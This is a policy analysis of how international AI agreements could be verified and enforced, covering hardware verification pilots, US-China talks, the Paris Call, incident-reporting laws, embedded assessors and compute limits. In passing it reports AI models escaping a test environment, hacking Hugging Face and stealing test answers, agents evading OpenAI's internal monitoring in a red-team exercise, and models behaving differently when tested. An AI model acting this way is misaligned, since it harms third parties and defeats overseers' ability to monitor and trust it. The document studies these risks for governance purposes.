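In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. She asks how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

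The most feasible way to check is a public database of news, company announcements, patents, research papers and chip shipments. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies ranked second because it depends on their goodwill. Krawec rated the feasibility of a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as low because no international body has the power to demand one.

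Scher and Thiergart gave almost the same inventory their highest rating, but they were asking whether states could carry it out if they wanted to, while Krawec was asking whether anyone could do so now. Her ranking is discouraging for the sample rule because the inventory, which she considers the least feasible of the three, would do much more to enforce the rule than a public database would. A database might reveal a large construction project or an unexplained order for chips, but it could not show what the chips were computing.

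### What engineers have built

Some of the components already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip has a feature called Confidential Computing, which can run code in a protected area that outsiders cannot read. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute piloted this kind of technology with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The three organisations ran safety tests on a model while keeping sensitive information confidential. The pilot showed that the method can work between willing partners, but it did not test whether the hardware could resist a government trying to cheat.

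Amodo's 2026 blog post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes more complete systems that two companies are working on. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says it is building a pilot that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes the work they did. It is also developing ways to analyse power use and to confirm that a chip's memory has been wiped. A rack holds dozens of chips, but a run big enough to break the sample rule would use thousands.

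Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods. According to the post, this team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is much better than a company testing its own product, because the attackers have no reason to protect it. But the developers wrote the post, and it gives no results from either project. Before relying on Amodo's pilot, a government would need to know how often it detects false declarations and how often it wrongly flags an honest operator. The post includes neither figure.

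Amodo names the Joint Verification Experiment, the paired American and Soviet nuclear tests of 1988, as a model for this work. In a small first version for AI, two governments could agree on one cluster, let one side hide undeclared work in it, and see whether the other side's inspectors find it.

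## What oversight of AI exists, and how much of it can be checked?

By December 2026 no government had agreed to let another inspect its data centres or re-run its training records. The United States and China had agreed to warn each other about accidents, several legislatures had required companies to report them, and two leading developers had let outside assessors in. For the most part, a foreign government could check this oversight only by reading what companies and assessors published.

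### Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

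An accident that July shows how such a channel could be useful. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

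If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would have known about the attack before American officials could explain that it was an accident. The channel would let Chinese officials ask what had happened, but American officials could answer only after the company had found out and told them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy in China, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Neither side could verify that the other was reporting everything, and the announcement set no penalty for failing to report.

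The next talks took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions better communication on AI risks and keeping AI under human control, but does not mention testing methods. The White House had not published its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

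Bessent later said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because a satellite can record a missile launch but not whether a person approved it.

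Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. He still sees some value in talks, which could help each government understand the risks.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security makes more detailed promises but lacks the two countries that matter most. The American and Chinese governments were not among the first signers, and neither were Google and Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November 2026, along with the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini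 birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list. Two weeks later, French president Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers agreed to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified outside experts test the models, and to build ways of shutting them down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signers will also publish test results, except sensitive ones, in a standard format in a shared public repository.

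The repository, if it is built, will resemble the common reporting tables of the Paris climate agreement. But a team of foreign experts reviews each climate report, and nobody yet does this for AI. Much will also depend on who decides which results are sensitive. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says he doesn't object to the text but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. Macron wants companies to accept the principles before they can sell in a market, which would give the call a penalty.

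The signers plan to build on the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded this group of public institutes in 2024, without China, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint test that year, American, British and Singaporean institutes examined the same Meta model. In 2025 members ran tests in several languages on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The institutes ran these exercises mainly to compare testing methods, not to judge the models.

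The joint tests are an early version of the key comparisons that metrology institutes use. They are much less demanding than the chemical weapons inspectorate's blind tests, which grade each laboratory. Without such grades, a government reading a foreign institute's favourable report cannot easily tell whether the model was safe or the test was weak.

The United Nations is at an earlier stage. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the end of the same summit, he called on them only to begin discussions. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

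In September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, proposed exploring an international institution that could "enable verification", as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* describes the UN's existing AI bodies, which are a forum for governments and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Both can inform governments, but neither is an inspectorate that could check compliance.

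### The White House accord

The United States has relied mostly on its companies' promises. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause in the order that rules out any compulsory licence for new models.

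On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team and an external auditor check that these controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the company's own board.

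The accord therefore keeps most of the information inside the company that produced it. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* (2026) that it also names no common auditor or testing method. As a result, two companies could pass audits that measured different things. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026) that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The administration's support for auditors is recent. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attended the signing lunch but had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

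In December the White House announced some deadlines, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for monitoring models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
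| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor, but unless the company publishes the auditor's findings, they will find it much harder to tell whether the audit was thorough.

### Reporting accidents by law

Some laws carry penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, and developers are already registering under it, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws apply in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

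The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It places the heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the earlier treaty example. These developers must test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission, the EU's executive, could start fining developers.

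| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
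| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and less than half an hour's revenue in California. A company could easily treat a fine as small as California's as a cost of doing business, although it might still fear the publicity.

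The Commission also has the strongest powers to check what companies tell it. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. New York's higher fine for later violations is a simple form of graduated enforcement. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

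A short reporting deadline helps only after somebody has noticed the incident. OpenAI could not have reported the break-in at Hugging Face before it knew that its models were responsible. Reporting also depends on how the law defines an incident. In California, losing control of a model counts if someone is killed or injured. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face break-in met that test.

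Companies send confidential incident reports to American or European authorities, and no treaty requires those authorities to share them with foreign governments. The Chinese government, for example, could read an American company's published framework but not its incident reports.

### Eighteen days in June

The harshest enforcement so far came from outside these laws. In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

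The US government cited national security for its order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's top models but gave no specific details, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported. The government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June.

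Five Democratic senators criticised the episode in a letter that August, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They accepted that officials might have been responding to a real danger, but objected that companies had no public standard to follow and could not predict when they might lose access to a model. They asked what notice and right of appeal a company would get, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. They also warned that customers would move to Chinese models, noting that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order. One share price is weak evidence for this, but a business that loses its main software overnight will want an alternative.

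Emergency enforcement needs to be quick and reversible. The order took effect within hours and the government could reverse it, but it was also the first step, and about as severe as a first step could be. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, so outsiders, including foreign governments, could not judge whether the danger justified cutting off every user. Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek.

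### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders see AI development most closely at companies that have invited them in. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR publishes its own reports. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions.

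OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had already used such access in a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and the developers' software rewards good results. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. An outsider would have been unlikely to find these gaps by reading the company's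 public documents.

METR has less power than a bank examiner, because examiners have legal powers and banks cannot ask them to leave. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot fine a company or stop a training run. It also assesses both companies, so if it lost its funding or its reputation, both would lose an assessor. These reports are still the best public evidence the Chinese or French government has about what happens inside either company, but to rely on them, it would have to trust an American non-profit and accept the redactions.

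### Asking for tools that did not exist

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down.

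Nolan describes the wording as careful and slightly vague, and the statement is a request rather than a plan. It is still good evidence of a gap, because the signers included people who would have to carry out a slowdown. A company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals, so each would want proof that the others had slowed too. The White House accord, signed two months later, does not provide that proof, because its auditors will assess whether a company's safety controls work, not how fast it is training its next model.

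## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

AI companies that want proof of their rivals' restraint must first agree with those rivals on what to measure. Public institutes could help by running blind comparisons like those between metrology laboratories. Such comparisons are cheap and would reveal few secrets.

However, an AI model's score depends on test conditions far more than a weight's measured mass depends on the scale. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up. Which company seems to be ahead therefore depends on which of Astra's scores is used. Both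 scores are correct, but a treaty restricting models that score above 90 per cent would cover Astra only if it were tested on the adapted set-up.

A standard test set-up is better for comparing laboratories, because all of them can repeat it. A safety limit should probably use the score from the best set-up anyone has found, since users will build their own software around a model. But that score can rise whenever somebody finds a better set-up, even if the model stays the same.

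Unlike chemical samples, AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares such models to malware that stays inactive until it has left the test environment. A blind test of AI would therefore have to keep the model from detecting the test, as well as hide the answers from the laboratory.

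### Words before numbers

Just after the September summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is linked to China's Ministry of State Security, proposed that China and the United States start by agreeing on common terms for AI risk. Liu Chong, one of its directors, argued that AI is changing too fast for a fixed red line, according to 최 in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a South Korean news report. He wants the two countries to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Their responses would then change with the level of risk, and neither country would have to share its technology.

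The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, similarly proposes that the two governments define which security threats from AI would justify slowing development.

Agreed definitions would make the new incident channel more useful, because each side would know what it had to report. The two governments do not yet use basic terms the same way. The US Commerce Department now calls AI chips "super intelligence" chips, as in BIS (2026), a press release from its export control bureau, while Liu uses "superintelligence" for a fast-changing danger. But definitions without a fixed limit are easier to stretch, because a government that wants to continue a training run can argue that the risk has not yet reached the agreed level, and inspectors have no number to check.

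### A limit that ages

Arms inspectors could measure physical signals, such as the neutrons that distinguished one Soviet missile from another. Help Net Security points out that a model's weights and code don't show in a comparable way whether the model would escalate a conflict. NIPP, an American security think tank, calls it a category error to count and cap AI as arms control does weapons, since AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy.

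That objection is strong against treaties on what models can do or how armies use them, but weaker against limits on large training runs, because states can count chips and measure electricity. SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, even though the missiles mattered more.

Limits on training compute weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. The table applies this rate to the earlier example, a six-month run on 16,000 H100 chips.

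| Years from now | Operations needed for the same result | H100s needed for a six-month run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 21 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,700 | 3.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 440 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 74 | 0.1 megawatts |

If negotiators lowered the limit every year to keep up, within two years the rule would cover anyone with a few hundred chips, including many people doing harmless work. Inspectors would then have to search for sites too small to stand out in satellite images.

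A limit of 10²⁶ training operations may already be too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models' recent gains in capability have come mostly from better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders cannot measure it well without access.

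Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a limit on all the compute a company spends on research should stay effective for longer than a limit on each run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a related measure, in which each company would log all its chip-hours by purpose and publish the share that went into making models more capable. They concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise their research as something else. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent, but this is an estimate, and no one has yet shown that the design works against companies trying to cheat.

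### Can a check reveal only compliance?

Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, thinks better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a treaty much like the declared-run rule in the earlier example. To check compliance, inspectors would want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would show a rival how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power and which buildings it uses for national security work.

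Better analysis makes both problems worse. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could learn from old reports. Daley expects a state with these fears to hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians on the other side who oppose the treaty can then cite this doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more fearful.

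Unlike a human inspector, a computer can check secret data and reveal only the result. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without showing the data. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes Lucid Computing's software as using this approach to give a yes or no on whether a chip is being used for training. If inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, the main obstacle to arms control that Coe and Vaynman identify would disappear.

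Even yes-or-no answers reveal something when there are enough of them. If 100 computer clusters each reported every day whether they were training a model, a rival would collect 36,500 answers a year and could see when each project began and ended. One answer a quarter for the whole country would reveal much less, but a violation could go unnoticed for three months. These methods also prove only that the right program ran on the data it received, not that the operator included every chip.

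Daley's own remedy, which he calls filterability, resembles the reply. The equipment should keep the compliance result separate from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. He cites an experiment that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. His argument is a prediction, since no AI treaty has yet been through the cycle he describes. It is most convincing for data centres that do civilian and military work on the same chips, and much less convincing for a site that only serves customers.

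Panda and McKeon advise designers of verification not to plan for the worst case. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and they think fears of rogue superintelligence, or of a rival crossing a key threshold first, play a similar role now. The dispute over Soviet test yields supports their advice, because Pentagon witnesses treated the whole margin of error as room for cheating. The advice is harder to follow if one undetected training run could give a rival a permanent advantage. Negotiators would need to agree on how large a secret run has to be before it matters, then build checks to catch runs of that size.

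### A ladder for a fast violation

Graduated enforcement suits many possible AI violations, such as late declarations, missing records and a few hundred chips in the wrong place. Daley suggests a rapid challenge procedure, with extra inspections or a loss of market access for violators. Responses to violations of the declared-run rule might escalate as follows.

| Step | Reason for taking it | Response | Days after the alarm |
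|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Unexplained chip-hours or a failed re-run | The operator explains and preserves its records | 0–3 |
| Inspection | A poor answer or none | Inspectors count chips and re-run more samples on site | 4–14 |
| Closer monitoring | A confirmed minor violation | More frequent checks for a year | From 15 |
| Restricted chip supply | A serious violation, or refusal to admit inspectors | Other members stop selling the state chips or renting them to it | From 30 |

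Suppose a state starts a banned six-month run and inspectors notice after two months. The last step, restricting the state's chip supply, begins a month later, when the run has three months left. The state already has the 16,000 chips it needs, so it can still finish the run. The restriction only penalizes the violation, by slowing the state's future growth.

Later penalties may be enough to deter cheating if the gain from it fades. A lasting lead in AI would keep benefiting the cheat even after cooperation had ended, so those penalties might not deter it. Other states also can't easily undo the violation. They can watch a government destroy a missile, but a government that deletes a model's weights could have copied them to any number of other drives. Daley writes that detecting a training run only after the model is trained and copied "provides information, not a warning".

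Better algorithms also leave less time to respond. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then in two years 16,000 chips will be able to match today's six-month run in about five days. An operator could use three of those days to answer the query.

The first step would therefore have to include a pause, in which the operator would save its work and stop the suspect chips until inspectors had an answer. At $2 a chip-hour, stopping 16,000 chips for three days would cost an honest operator about $2.3 million. The other members could refund that after a false alarm. A pause is quick and reversible, but it needs equipment that raises the alarm during the run, and it works only at sites inspectors know about.

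### Chip supply as leverage

The United States restricts China's supply of advanced chips, but Chinese companies that could not buy them had been renting them abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and exporters must find out who owns a data centre's customers.

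The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100s and that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years on 750 H100s. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the same result would take about three and a half months in two years' time, so this threshold would also become less restrictive.

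The rule shows how much leverage a government can get from controlling chip supply. One government can impose conditions on data centres on several continents, and it has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Few members of a climate or fishing agreement could do anything similar. Checking who owns the customers would also help inspectors find out who was using which chips.

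The rule has a serious flaw as a way to enforce an AI agreement, though. China has no agreed rule on AI safety that it could obey to have the chip restrictions lifted, whereas Greece regained its access to carbon trading by fixing its emissions inventory, and Monaco left the FATF's grey list by passing laws. The United States has already restricted the chip supply, so it also has less left to threaten if China breaks a future agreement. European governments had the same problem with Iran when they restored UN sanctions.

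The way Washington introduced the rule may add to the mistrust. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American officials now say their 2023 rules already banned renting chips to Chinese companies in this way, though those rules did not explicitly say so and many companies had assumed it was legal. A Chinese government deciding whether to sign an agreement could reasonably ask whether American officials would later reinterpret the agreement too.

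Chinese officials also distrust monitoring devices inside chips. In 2025, after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, Nvidia faced a rebuke in China, according to Free Times. Location reporting would help inspectors, but a rival could use remote shutdown as a weapon in a trade war or an armed conflict. Washington is suspicious of Chinese technology too, and has considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS adds that Alibaba banned internal use of Claude after a report of a backdoor in it appeared in a Chinese database, and warns that such reciprocal steps could undermine the AI dialogue.

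Chip supply might work better as a reward for joining, as trade in the controlled chemicals did under the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement could offer chip licences to data centres that admit inspectors, whoever their customers are. But the United States would have to give up some of its lead, which Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend, partly for more leverage in negotiations (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). The offer would also lose value as China made better chips of its own.

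### Do the checks share weak points?

The redundancy lesson applies to AI almost unchanged, including the warning that several checks can fail together. Lucid's and Amodo's methods could fail together even though one relies on security features in the chip and the other repeats some of the work. Free Times reports that neither can detect training in a hidden data centre and that both need the inspected party's goodwill.

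A government that can afford a third check should spend the money on intelligence, whistleblowers or tracing chips from the factory, because another check that worked only at known sites would still miss secret ones. Electricity monitoring is partly independent because it doesn't rely on the chip's own report. Inspectors could get grid data without entering the building, but they would still need the host's permission for detailed readings.

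Inspectors can also share weaknesses, such as a bias towards one side. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that, as an inspector, a country without leading AI companies, such as Australia, would have none of its own to favour and less reason to steal a rival's methods, but acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Two inspection teams, one acceptable to each side, could instead examine the same records separately, much as the chemical weapons inspectorate sends each sample to at least two laboratories.

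Inspectors will probably use AI to analyse their evidence, which creates a newer risk of shared failure. If two inspection teams rely on the same model, a trick that fools one team will probably fool the other.

### What would the leader gain?

Mutual benefit is the hardest feature to carry over to AI. Most countries gained from protecting the ozone layer, but the leader in AI may think it can win. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former American official Chris McGuire says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A leader that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept limits, and its rival has little reason to accept second place if it thinks it can catch up.

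Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to each side. If they race, the leader has a chance p of a lasting advantage worth 10, and otherwise gets 1. Racing is then worth 10p + (1 − p) to the leader, so it prefers the agreement only if p is below one third. If p is one half, racing is worth 5.5 and the leader stays out of the agreement. But suppose racing also carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident, which is worth −20 to each side. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 5.5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.95, and the same leader would do better to join. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how heavily the leader's decision depends on whether it believes racing could be disastrous for itself too.

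There are some signs of such a belief. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". But the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and may not reflect official policy. Two governments can also both fear AI and still want to limit different things. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, one of them to the political regime.

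American officials object to binding limits. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American slowdown could give China the advantage, Free Times reports, and the administration says verification tools are not ready for a treaty. Vance's objection applies to slowing down alone, which a verified agreement would avoid. The objection about tools is fair for now, but it is also a reason to fund better ones. Even within the dialogue, people disagree about its aim. McGuire wants it to lead to modest limits on both countries' AI, while Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating it as an arms control negotiation.

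The leader might accept a more modest bargain, such as Daley's, in which each side would warn the other about large training runs without having to limit them. This would reduce the danger of surprise. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A leader that expects this has no incentive to join.

Leading companies could gain more directly. Each would have proof that its rivals had slowed down, and could use the computing power freed from research to serve paying customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent serving customers. A company short of chips might welcome this, but one that was behind its rivals might see the agreement as a way to keep it behind.

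Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk, think a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict that Trump and Xi will instead make their own deal after an AI accident kills many people, but say the United States could not yet verify that China was complying. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working verification tools, the data centres could serve customers again while the ban on training continued, so each side would give up much less by agreeing.
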